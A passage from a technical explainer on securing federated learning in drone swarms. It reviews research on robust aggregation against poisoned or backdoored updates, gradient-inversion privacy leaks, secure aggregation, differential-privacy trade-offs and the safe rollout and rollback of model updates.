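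### Can the old rules be repaired?

Fang and colleagues argue that the field doesn't need ever more complicated rules. Their method, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates and then applies the ordinary median or trimmed mean:

1. For each weight, the server records the largest and smallest values that the clients sent. This gives two lists of extremes.
2. It measures how far each client's whole update is from the nearer of these two lists.
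3. It selects the update that is furthest from the extremes and adds copies of it, by default one for every two clients.
4. It applies the median or trimmed mean to the real updates and the copies together.

The copies make the set more uniform, so extreme values have less influence. On MNIST, FoundationFL brought the error under the Trim attack back to 5 per cent with either rule. On movement data from 30 people's phones, which differ naturally from person to person, it cut the trimmed mean's error under the same attack from 26 to 8 per cent.

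The mathematical proof doesn't cover the method that the team tested. It assumes that the server produces the synthetic updates from clean data with the same distribution as all the clients' data combined. In the tested method, the server has no such data and copies a client's update, which could come from an attacker. With ten drones and five copies, there are 15 values for each weight. If three colluding drones send the same update and the server copies it, eight of the 15 values are theirs, so the median is exactly the value they sent.

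The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of deep networks, although FoundationFL worked on them in the experiments. Mouri and colleagues did not attack FoundationFL, so neither paper shows whether it would stop independent attackers. FoundationFL also makes the cable problem worse, because the one drone that has encountered the cable now supplies one value in 15 instead of one in ten.

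### Three tests for drones and similar networks

Three studies from 2026 apply these ideas to drone swarms or to networks with similar constraints, though none included a test in flight. Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues defend a shared detector of false satellite signals (*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*). Huang and Yang try to remove backdoors when there is no central server (*TASER*). Li, Bhujel and colleagues try to ensure that every member of a group holds the same model (*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*).

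| Study | Clients | Data | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedrzejczak and colleagues | 10 simulated drones | Recorded signals from one receiver | Computer simulation |
| Huang and Yang | 200 simulated clients | Standard image sets | Computer simulation |
| Li and colleagues | 4 to 13 networked computers | Standard image sets | Graphics processors and Raspberry Pi 4s |

### A drone that exaggerates its accuracy

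GPS spoofing means transmitting fake satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. Jedrzejczak and colleagues trained a small network to recognise such signals, dividing 114,000 recorded examples among ten simulated drones. Some proposed systems give more weight to updates from drones that report higher accuracy, but the aggregator can't check these reports because the test data are private.

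Two of the ten drones tried to plant a backdoor that would make the detector accept spoofed signals whenever one particular measurement looked genuine. They altered 40 per cent of their spoofed examples so that this measurement looked genuine, and labelled those examples as authentic. They also tripled the size of their updates and reported an accuracy of 99 per cent.

| Aggregation rule | Counterfeit signals with the trigger accepted |
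|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 63.7% |
| Plain average | 87.8% |
| Average weighted by reported accuracy | 94.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.5% |
| FLTrust | 71.5% |
| Median | 70.1% |
| Krum | 67.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.3% |
| Behavioural probing with median | 61.0% |

The exaggeration gave the attackers only modest extra influence. If honest drones report an accuracy of about 71 per cent, the figure for the honestly trained model, each attacker's weight rises from 10 to about 13 per cent. The team did not test attackers that reported their true accuracy, so the exact effect of the false report is unknown.

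The team's defence, behavioural probing, tests the submitted models instead of relying on their reported accuracy. The aggregator keeps 6,000 trusted examples. It takes the spoofed examples, changes one measurement at a time to a typical genuine value and runs every submitted model on the resulting sets. If a model does much worse than the median client on one of these sets, the aggregator reduces its trust in that model. It then takes the median of the trust-weighted updates. The defence flagged the attackers in every round and an honest drone only once in 288 checks.

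Multi-Krum did nearly as well with far less computing, but only when it was set for the right number of attackers. When it was set for two attackers but faced four, it did worse than plain averaging had done against two. Probing has no such setting, and it still worked against four attackers.

When the drones' data differed, with the share of spoofed examples ranging from 12 to 72 per cent, honest models also disagreed on the test sets and the probing no longer flagged any attacker. The median step supplied nearly all the remaining protection. The main tests also favoured the defence, because the aggregator changed each measurement to the same typical value that the attackers had used. Even without an attack, the detector caught only 53 per cent of ordinary spoofed signals.

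### Backdoors in a swarm without a server

In a swarm without a server, each drone exchanges updates with the neighbours it can reach. It receives only a few updates per round, which makes unusual ones hard to identify, and its neighbours keep changing, which makes it hard to learn which ones to trust. Stealthy backdoor updates are even harder to detect because they resemble legitimate ones.

TASER examines the frequencies in each update rather than looking for unusual clients. It treats the long list of weight changes as a signal and rewrites it as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. Huang and Yang found that stealthy backdoors concentrate in a band of middle frequencies. They suggest this is because attackers imitate honest updates at low frequencies and avoid suspicious noise at high ones, which leaves mostly the middle for the backdoor.

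Each drone decides which frequencies to keep:

1. It trains on several small batches of its own data and converts each batch's update into frequencies.
2. It scores each frequency by its strength and by how consistently the batches agree on its direction.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring frequencies, for example the top 10 per cent, and asks its neighbours for only those parts of their updates.
4. It combines the parts and converts the result back into weight changes.

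A frequency with values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 over four batches scores higher than one with values of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The two are equally strong, but the second frequency's values cancel out.

In the simulation, 40 of the 200 clients were malicious, and ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The clients trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median largely failed to stop the backdoors, and sometimes did worse than no defence because they selected malicious updates. TASER kept the attacks' success rate below 20 per cent. It lowered normal accuracy by about 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on EMNIST.

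A backdoor that still works up to one time in five is a serious risk if the trigger makes a drone ignore an obstacle. Neither attack was designed to evade TASER, and an attacker who knew the method could try to hide a backdoor in the frequencies that drones keep. The paper contains no proof of the theoretical guarantees claimed in its abstract.

When TASER kept 30 per cent of the frequencies, some of the backdoor survived, but keeping only 5 per cent severely damaged the model. TASER keeps fewer frequencies when bandwidth is low, so a jammed swarm could end up with a poor model even if no one tries to plant a backdoor. Because each drone chooses frequencies using only its own data, it may also discard the parts of a neighbour's update that relate to an obstacle it has never seen.

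### Why drones without a server hold different models

A central server sends the same model to every drone. Without a server, each drone averages its model with its neighbours' models, so drones with different neighbours can end up with different models. Take three drones in a line, where A and C can each reach only B. After training, a certain weight is 0 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.9 in C. A averages its value with B's and gets 0.15, B averages all three and gets 0.4, and C averages its value with B's and gets 0.6. Further averaging would bring these values together, but each drone also trains on its own data in every round, which moves them apart again. Two drones may then classify the same vehicle differently, so testing one drone's model doesn't establish that the others are safe.

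A malicious drone can widen the gap by sending different updates to different neighbours, which is called equivocation. Attackers can also exploit their position in the swarm. If a drone can reach only three others and two of them are attackers, most of the drones it hears from are malicious, even if those two are the only attackers in a swarm of ten.

The system built by Li and colleagues, DFL-C, makes the group agree on a set of updates before anyone combines them. It requires

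N ≥ 3F + 1

where N is the number of drones and F the number that may be Byzantine. Ten drones can therefore tolerate three. Each drone sends its update to all the others, which repeat what they received, and an update counts only if at least N − F drones, here seven, report the same version. Any two groups of seven among ten share at least four members, so at least one honest drone is in both. An honest drone repeats only one version, so two versions of the same update can't both pass.

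The drones then agree on a common set of at least seven updates, of which at most three can be malicious. They all apply the same formula to that set, so they get the same model.

Updates that the drones agree on can still be bad, so DFL-C also gives each drone a trust score. The score falls if a drone's updates are far from the others' or change sharply between rounds. A drone that meets a new obstacle may send updates that do both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sudden but legitimate changes can lower the score and leave a remedy to future work.

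The score changes slowly, because each round's result counts for only 20 per cent of it. An honest drone whose updates suddenly score zero keeps 80 per cent of its influence in that round, so anything new it has discovered can still count. But a drone that an enemy takes over mid-mission would still have about a third of its influence after five rounds of bad updates. Only equivocation cuts the score to zero at once.

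Li and colleagues compared DFL-C with BALANCE, in which each computer judges its neighbours' updates separately. The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, when some of the ten computers trained on false labels.

| Clients' data | DFL-C, every computer | BALANCE, mean | BALANCE, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 88.6% | 82% | 75–87% |
| Moderately different | 79.2% | 71% | 57–81% |
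| Very different | 68.3% | 55% | 35–69% |

With very different data, the best computer under BALANCE did as well as any under DFL-C, but the worst was right only about a third of the time. In a swarm, one of the drones would be flying with that worst model. Differences in data did far more harm than the attackers. With very different data and no attack, DFL-C scored 69.4 per cent, so the false labels lowered its score by about 1 point and the differences in data lowered it by roughly 20.

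Reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model and up to tens of seconds for larger ones. Training was slower, with one round taking 3 to 10 seconds on graphics processors but 1 to 4 hours on a Raspberry Pi 4, far longer than a small drone can fly. The number of messages also grows quickly with group size, and Li and colleagues claim only that the method is practical for groups of up to about 13.

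DFL-C assumes that messages between honest drones eventually arrive, however late. If jamming or losses permanently cut off four drones in a swarm of ten, the remaining six can't complete another round, which requires seven. Even if all six are honest, they have to continue with the last model they agreed on.

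## Privacy protections and their effect on safety checks

Federated learning keeps the footage on the drones, but each update depends on that footage and can reveal some of it. The usual protections hide each update or add noise to it. Both make a corrupted update harder to find, because most filters against poisoning compare the drones' individual updates.

### What an update can reveal

A drone's camera records people without their consent, along with their homes, cars and movements. Military footage also shows where a unit is operating and what it has found. In their survey of networks that combine sensing with communication, Li and colleagues warn that an adversary could intercept and analyse model updates as well as sensing signals. Encrypting the radio link stops most eavesdroppers, but the aggregator normally decrypts the updates, so its operator or an intruder who has broken into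 it could still inspect them.

Updates carry traces of images because of how training calculates gradients. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's brightness times an error signal shared by all of the neuron's weights. If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and the error signal is −0.3, the gradients are −0.06, −0.24 and −0.15. These have the same proportions as the pixels, so they reproduce the picture up to a scaling factor. Training on many images adds their patterns together, which makes them harder to separate.

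Model updates leak training labels more easily than images. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) relies on earlier findings that an attacker can often recover the labels from the gradients of the last layer. In a military fleet, the labels alone may reveal what a drone has seen. If an update mainly changes the score for one type of air-defence vehicle, the drone that sent it has probably seen one.

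*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model. The national privacy authority concluded that the model's weights might expose patients' data, and the project ended after the pilot. According to the paper, Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that developers assess the specific risks.

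### When images can be rebuilt

The usual attack, gradient inversion, starts from a random image. The attacker calculates the update this image would produce, compares it with the real one and adjusts the image to bring the two updates closer. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that newer attacks handle large batches of images and combine information leaked over several training rounds.

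Most experiments have attacked image classifiers. Valadi and colleagues ran what they believe are the first tests on object detectors. They attacked three, including YOLOv8 nano, the model on Scaleout's drone. They made the attacker's task easy by computing each update from a single image and giving the attacker the labels. When the client computed updates in the normal training mode, the attack produced only noise or weak colour for all three detectors. YOLOv8 nano leaked a faint but visible image only when the client computed its update in inference mode.

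The team attributes the difference to the averages the network uses for normalisation. In training mode, YOLOv8 nano calculates them from the current images, which the attacker doesn't have, but in inference mode it uses fixed averages. An engineer who freezes the averages to reduce forgetting would therefore put the detector in the mode that leaked.

To find out why the attacks failed, the team looked at points between a random image and the true one. At each point, they compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps. For YOLOv8 nano in training mode, at least one random step matched the update better than the step towards the true image in 97 per cent of comparisons, so the update gave the attacker almost no guidance towards the true image. In inference mode, no random step matched the update better.

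Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout, which sells federated learning, but they have published their attack code, so others can check the result. The experiment tried only one image per setting, used a YOLOv8 nano with random weights and assumed that the server followed the rules. It also excluded attackers who know what real images tend to look like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* covers this case for another type of network, using an image generator trained on public data to restrict the search to plausible pictures. A generator can invent details, so a convincing reconstructed face may not be the one the drone filmed.

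Other networks leak far more training data. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128, using a server that only observed. The attack requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer and a client that sends a single gradient, and it was tested on random initial weights. The result doesn't transfer directly to a drone's detector, because YOLOv8 nano begins with a convolutional layer and each client in federated averaging usually takes many training steps before it sends an update.

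Attacks that reconstruct images from gradients don't transfer directly to learned flight controllers. According to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reconstructed states, actions and rewards can violate the laws of motion in the drone's environment.

It therefore looks difficult today to rebuild a frame from an update to an ordinary, normally trained detector. But no one has proved it impossible, and someone who stores the updates can try again when better attacks appear.

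### Three drones and their masks

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no single update. Each pair of drones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One drone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out when the aggregator adds up the updates. The table shows this for one weight.

| | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C | Sum |
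|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +5.2 | −5.2 | – | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | −1.7 | – | +1.7 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | – | +3.4 | −3.4 | 0 |
| Number sent | 3.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 | 0.3 |

Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to take any value. Each pair of drones generates its masks from a shared key, so they don't have to send the masks. The main message stays about as large as the original update.

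The masks no longer cancel out if a drone loses its connection. If drone C drops out after A and B have sent their numbers, the aggregator gets 3.8 − 1.7 = 2.1, although A and B's true updates add up to 0.4. The drones therefore exchange encrypted pieces of their keys in advance, so those still connected can use them to remove C's masks. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) presents a protocol for simple devices that must handle both dropouts and attackers.

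In a small swarm, even the sum can reveal an individual update. An enemy who controls A and B can subtract their updates from the sum, 0.3, to get C's update, −0.1. *Images in Motion?* (2025) warns that an attacker who knows who took part could also separate individual updates from a total. If C misses one round, and A and B send roughly the same updates as before, the sum changes by roughly the amount C had contributed.

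Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also note that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training data. Engineers therefore usually combine secure aggregation with differential privacy.

### What the aggregator can no longer check

The median of the three true updates is 0.1. The median of the masked numbers is −1.7, which depends on the masks and gives no information about the updates. If drone C maliciously sends 10 instead of −0.1, its masked number becomes 8.3, which looks as random as the others. The sum rises to 10.4, so the aggregator can tell that something is wrong but not which drone is responsible.

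Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and behavioural probing all require access to individual updates or models. Without that access, the aggregator can discard the whole round, but then one malicious drone can stop the fleet from learning. The aggregator can also test the combined model, but a backdoor would pass any test that lacks the trigger.

Computers can calculate a median on hidden numbers, but this takes a lot of computation, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. An ordinary program compares two numbers digit by digit and stops at the first difference. With hidden numbers, stopping early would reveal where they differ, so the program has to process every digit. Sorting ten values in a fixed order of steps takes 29 of these slow comparisons. A 10.7-megabyte detector holds about 2.7 million four-byte weights,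 so finding the median of each weight across ten models would require about 78 million comparisons.

### Proving that a hidden update is within limits

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A drone can use one to show that its hidden update stays within a limit:

1. The drone publishes a commitment, a sealed version of its update that it can't change later.
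2. It proves that the sealed update is no larger than the limit, and that the masked numbers it sends come from the same update.
3. The aggregator checks the proof and includes only the drones that pass.

Lesaignoux and colleagues list RiseFL as a system that checks individual updates this way. *ByzSFL* (2025) also combines robust, secure aggregation with zero-knowledge proofs.

A limit on update size prevents the largest attacks, but it has to shrink as training proceeds, because near the end even a small malicious update can outweigh the honest ones. It also can't detect a backdoor hidden in an update of normal size.

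In the system built by Lesaignoux's team, the aggregator excludes updates that point in an unusual direction and then proves that it followed the published rule. Average accuracy fell by less than 4 per cent under attack. Creating and checking the proofs takes minutes at the scale the team studied, which would be acceptable at a ground node between flights but too long for an update that a drone needs within seconds. The aggregator still sees every update, because the proofs hide updates only from outsiders. The team chose not to hide updates from the aggregator, saying that a single article could not address every threat.

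### Protected hardware, shared calculations and groups

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its data secret even from the computer's owner. Drones can send encrypted updates to it, and it can run an ordinary median or Krum on them and release only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues name SEAR as one such system. It avoids computationally heavy arithmetic on hidden numbers, and each drone sends its update only once. But everyone has to trust the chip and its maker, and enemies who capture the aggregator can take as long as they need to attack the hardware.

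In another approach, each drone splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to every other drone. The drones do calculations on the shares, and the aggregator receives only the distances between the updates, which are enough to run Krum. BREA and ByzSecAgg use this approach with rules similar to Multi-Krum, while ShieldFL compares the directions of encrypted updates.

Sharing takes a lot of bandwidth. In the simplest version with ten drones, each drone sends nine shares, and each share is as large as its update. For the 10.7-megabyte detector, that totals 96 megabytes. Over a link of one megabit per second, sending the shares takes about 13 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for the update alone. More efficient schemes pack several values into each share.

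Group checks need less cryptography. The aggregator divides the drones into groups, uses secure aggregation within each group and takes the median of the group averages. Larger groups give more privacy but tolerate fewer attackers because, as with bucketing, one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. The table shows this trade-off for ten drones, assuming each attacker is in a different group.

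| Drones in each group | Number of groups | Attackers the median tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no secrecy) | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 (full secure aggregation) | 1 | 0 |

Pairs of drones tolerate two attackers, but each drone could subtract its own update from the pair's sum to get its partner's. Groups of three or four offer a little more privacy but tolerate only one attacker.

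Overlapping groups can identify the attacker. Suppose nine drones form a three-by-three grid, and the aggregator tests the sum of the updates in each row and column on trusted data. If the second row and the third column both fail, the drone where they cross is the suspect. The aggregator can't work out the nine separate updates from the six sums. However, each drone has to mask and send its update twice, which doubles the traffic, and a malicious drone could send a clean update to one of its groups.

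### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much one item of data can affect what a drone shares. For any two datasets that differ in one item, and any set of possible results S, it requires

P(result in S, with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding the item can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1 it can be at most about 2.7 times as likely. δ allows small exceptions to these limits.

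The protected item may be one image or everything a client holds, and the choice matters for video. If the guarantee covers single images and a person appears in 100 frames, the ε for that person can be 100 times larger. An ε of 0.1, which looks strong, can then become 10, which allows the probability of a given training result to differ by a factor of about 22,000 depending on whether that person's images were included.

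Drones usually meet the requirement through clipping and noise:

1. The drone calculates a gradient for each image in a batch.
2. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the drone shrinks it to that length. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. The drone averages the gradients and adds random noise to every weight's value.
4. It sends the noisy result.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, use a standard formula for the noise in one training step:

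standard deviation = 2C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ (b × ε)

Here b is the number of images in the batch. With C at 1, b at 50, ε at 0.5 and δ at one in a million, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.42 for each weight. Across 2.7 million weights, the noise has a length of about 700, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Averaging over many drones and many steps cancels much of the noise, but each extra step weakens the overall privacy of the training.

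### Why ten drones lose more than 10,000 phones

The error that noise adds to the average depends on the number of clients and on who adds the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If a trusted aggregator adds it once to the sum of n clients' updates, the average has an error of 1/n. If each client adds its own noise, the errors partly cancel, and the average has an error of 1/√n.

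| Who adds the noise | Error with 10 drones | Error with 10,000 phones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aggregator, once | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Every client | 0.32 | 0.01 | 32 |

A swarm of ten drones has up to 1,000 times the error of a large phone network at the same noise setting. A larger ε would reduce the error but weaken privacy.

Secure aggregation allows the smaller error without a trusted aggregator. Each of ten drones adds noise of only 0.32, the sum then contains noise of 1, and the aggregator never sees the individual updates with their smaller noise. The least damaging way for a swarm to add noise therefore depends on the protocol that prevents the aggregator from inspecting individual updates. It also depends on every drone adding its share, so a captured or disconnected drone leaves the others with less protection.

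### Rare hazards in the noise

Clipping and noise can do the most harm to the detection of objects that appear in few images. Suppose that in a batch of 100 images, 99 show common objects and one shows a power cable. The detector already handles the common objects well, so each of those images gives a gradient of length 0.5. It misses the cable, so that image gives a gradient of length 10.

With C at 1, clipping leaves the common gradients unchanged but cuts the cable's gradient by 90 per cent. If the common gradients all point the same way, they contribute 0.495 to the average, and the cable contributes 0.01. With the same privacy setting as before, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.21. After one step, the common signal is more than twice the noise, while the cable's signal is about 21 times smaller than the noise. Averaging over around 450 such steps would reduce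 the noise to the size of the cable's signal.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because the updates from common images rarely all point in the same direction. But the conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single item, while a new hazard may appear in only one image or on only one drone. A robust aggregation rule such as the median may discard that drone's update as an outlier, and the noise added for privacy then obscures whatever remains. An average score would hide the loss, so the operator has to compare each class's score with and without the privacy protection.

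### The limits on having all three

Robust rules work best when honest updates lie close together, and privacy noise pushes them apart. Guerraoui and colleagues analysed this conflict for a server that follows the rules but may try to learn the clients' data. They built on a known condition for robust aggregation:

spread of honest gradients ÷ length of the true gradient ≤ k

The limit k depends on the aggregation rule and the share of Byzantine clients. The noise increases the spread in proportion to √d, where d is the number of weights. The condition therefore continues to hold only if the batch size grows with √d or the share of Byzantine clients shrinks.

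For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights, the paper says that each client needs a batch of more than 5,000 images. That figure is only the square root of the number of weights, and the full inequality gives a larger minimum. If one client in ten is Byzantine, ε is 0.5 and δ is one in a million, the MDA rule, which averages the updates that lie closest together, requires a batch of at least 34,000 images for ResNet-50 and about 11,000 for a detector with 2.7 million weights. A small drone can't process that many images for each training step.

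Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a model with 69 weights to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients, five of them Byzantine. With batches of 50, training withstood either the privacy noise or an attack alone, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, it withstood both together. They therefore describe the conflict as a practical difficulty that is not strictly impossible to overcome.

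The theory is limited because its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails the condition might still work. The analysis also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source, which would be unusual for drones in different places, and it measures privacy separately for each step.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) dropped that condition in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, and counted privacy over the whole training run. They proved that the error can't fall below roughly

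d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

Here n is the number of clients, f is how many may be Byzantine, m is the number of examples each client holds, and G measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The error is how far the model's average loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible value. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

The first term is the penalty for privacy alone, the third is the penalty for robustness alone, and the middle term is the extra penalty for having both. The first term is d/f times as large as the middle one, or 2.7 million times for a detector with 2.7 million weights and one bad drone. This is more encouraging than the 2021 result, but the privacy penalty is still large for a small fleet. With everything else equal, the first term is 1,000 times larger for ten drones than for 10,000 phones. Doubling the examples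 on each drone divides the first two terms by four but leaves the third unchanged.

The proof assumes that the server follows the protocol but may try to infer clients' data, that a minority of clients are Byzantine, and that each client must protect its own data. The lower bound applies to very strong privacy, with ε below about 0.02 for ten drones holding 1,000 examples each. Allouah and colleagues present a method that matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, but they prove this only for losses with a single minimum, unlike those of deep networks.

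That method compares every group of n − f updates and averages the group that varies least in its most variable direction. The computation required rises steeply with f. With ten drones and three attackers there are 120 groups to compare, but with 100 clients and ten attackers there are about 17 trillion, so the method is more practical for small swarms. The median takes much less computation, but its known error bound multiplies the middle term by d.

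All of this assumes that the clients don't trust the server. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that with a trusted server, privacy and robustness can be mutually beneficial, since both limit the influence of any single contribution. A fleet with one operator and a well-guarded server may therefore gain more from inspecting updates than from hiding them. Allied armies or competing delivery firms that share a model have a stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of hiding their updates.

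### Positions that privacy would hide

Drones flying close together have to know where the others are, so they exchange positions many times a second. Those messages can reveal a military unit's location or a delivery customer's address.

Adding noise to drones' reported positions directly weakens collision avoidance. A common method adds a random error with an average size of r/ε along each axis, where r is the distance the method is meant to hide. Hiding a difference of 1 metre at ε = 0.5 gives an average error of 2 metres, and about 5 per cent of errors exceed 6 metres. A drone that must stay 1 metre from another would need to keep about 7 metres from the other drone's reported position to allow for most of these errors.

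Repeated messages also weaken privacy. If a hovering drone sends 100 positions, each with fresh noise, a listener can average them and reduce the typical error to about 0.3 metres. The total ε can rise from 0.5 for one message to 50 for all 100. Adding the same error to every message would prevent the averaging, but the other drones would then avoid the wrong place for the whole flight.

A more practical arrangement is for each drone to send its exact position, encrypted, only to nearby drones. Onboard cameras or radar could also measure the distance between two drones without any message. Encryption doesn't protect the positions if a drone in the swarm is captured, but that drone's sensors could often detect its neighbours anyway.

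### HF-GAT and its adaptive noise

HF-GAT, the simulated collision-avoidance system presented by Shit and Subudhi, adds noise both to positions and to model updates. It shares positions at a fixed ε of 0.5. For updates, it adjusts ε to a threat score between 0 and 1:

threat = 0.5 × rejected updates + 0.3 × unusual behaviour + 0.2 × communication problems

ε = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − threat)

Each of the three inputs also runs from 0 to 1. If they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, the threat score is 0.4 and ε is 0.64. At the highest threat, ε falls to 0.1, and the noise is ten times as large as when there is no threat.

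This rule adds the most noise when distinguishing honest updates from malicious ones matters most. It can also create a feedback loop. More noise makes honest updates look more unusual, so the filter may reject more of them, which raises the threat score and the noise again. An attacker could start this loop deliberately by sending obviously bad updates. More poisoning also doesn't mean that anyone is learning more about the drones' data, so it's a poor reason to strengthen privacy protections.

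In the AirSim simulator, HF-GAT had a collision rate of at most 6 per cent under attack, compared with over 40 per cent for plain averaging, and a mission success rate of 89.1 per cent. Shit and Subudhi leave hardware-in-the-loop tests to future work. They don't state the share of attackers, the number of runs or the position error in metres. HF-GAT differs from plain averaging in its structure as well as its filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed or how many collisions the noise caused.

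The paper describes the filter inconsistently. In one place, the filter removes the highest and lowest 20 per cent of values. In another, it removes as many values from each end as there may be attackers, up to almost a third of the drones. With ten drones and three attackers, the first version removes only two values from each end, so one malicious value can remain. The published algorithm also does not limit each drone to one update per round. With ten drones, it combines updates as soon as seven have arrived, so one drone could supply four of them if they passed the initial anomaly check.

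HF-GAT does not use secure aggregation, so its regional server can inspect each noisy update, and only the noise protects the updates from the server. The tests measured collisions, mission success and delay, but no one tried to recover a drone's position or data, so the tests provide no evidence about privacy.

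## Testing, releasing and undoing an update

Even with robust aggregation and privacy protections, an operator still has to check that an updated shared model is safe to fly. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones lost power in mid-air at a test range in Oregon while the company was testing a software upgrade. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty readings from laser sensors led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. The first drone fell from 66 metres and the second fell four minutes later. Neither source describes a change to a learned model, but a badly retrained landing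 model could cause the same kind of crash.

### From training to the fleet

A between-flight update leaves time for a full release sequence. This one extends the steps that Hellander described for Scaleout's ground nodes:

1. The ground station signs the approved file with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the file.
2. Engineers run the new version on fixed safety cases, which are labelled images or simulated flights that they never use for training. Each class needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a lost skill.
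3. The new version runs in shadow mode, silently processing live sensor data beside the current one.
4. The operator loads it on a few drones.
5. The operator watches those drones for a set number of flights before releasing it to the rest.
6. Every drone keeps the old version in storage.

A signature shows who approved a file but not whether the model is good, because a poisoned model that passes the tests also gets a valid signature. An attacker could also resend an old signed version with a known fault, so the drone should refuse old versions except the one the operator has marked for rollback.

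Silent testing finds disagreements efficiently. If two detectors disagree on 40 of 10,000 frames, a person has to label only those 40. But it misses every frame on which both make the same mistake, and it can't show how errors build up. Suppose a new planner would make the drone drift towards a wall at 10 centimetres a second. In a silent test the old planner keeps the drone on course, so each new plan starts from a good position and looks only slightly wrong. If the new planner were in control, the drone would be a metre off course after ten seconds.

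A limited release exposes fewer aircraft to a fault, but the fault can take longer to appear. If a new version causes a crash on one flight in 50 and two drones each fly it five times a day, the chance of seeing at least one crash is 18 per cent on the first day and reaches 95 per cent after 15 days. During that time, the fleet flies with two different models.

### What a drone can check in the air

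A drone that receives a new version by radio can carry out some of these steps on board. If the drone trains its own weights, no outside party has tested or signed them.

| Step | In flight, on a small computer | With a broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signature | Takes a fraction of a second | Works if the drone already stores the public key |
| Run safety cases | A small stored set only | Works, but no one can review a borderline result |
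| Run silently | Possible if the computer can run both models | Works, but no one can label the disagreements |
| Release to a few drones | Impossible for one drone updating alone | The operator can't start or stop the release |
| Watch | Simple limits, such as height and speed | The operator hears of a fault only later |
| Roll back | Possible if the old version is on board | Software on the drone has to make the decision |

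Computing time is the main constraint. At the speed of the Raspberry Pi 5 in the indoor replay study, two detectors running in turn would each process about 2.4 images a second, and a test of 1,000 stored images would occupy the computer for three and a half minutes. A crash can also destroy the only copy of a model trained in flight, so FIRA sends some of the weights to the ground.

### Why rollback can come too late

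Rolling back an update restores the old weights but not the drone's position, speed or battery charge. Suppose a faulty obstacle model lets a drone fly at 10 metres per second until it is 8 metres from a wall. If the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so even a perfect model loaded at that moment can't prevent the collision. The old model may also perform badly there, because its tests probably didn't start from positions it would never have flown into.

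Other effects of the bad version remain after a rollback. If it added 500 wrongly labelled images to the replay store, the next round of training will teach the restored model the same mistakes. Operators therefore need to save each version with its settings, normalisation averages and a record of its training data.

Switching at the wrong moment can cause a fault even when both versions are good. In the earlier example based on Neural-Fly, a feature of 2 and a coefficient of 1.5 cancelled 3 newtons of wind force. If a new network outputs a feature of 4 for the same conditions, the drone pushes with 6 newtons until the coefficient adapts. If loading a new detector interrupts detection for half a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres without detecting anything.

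Switching models is safest when the drone is on the ground. If it has to switch in the air, it should hover in open space and load the new model before stopping the old one. It should never switch during a landing.

### Three hundred flights for one per cent

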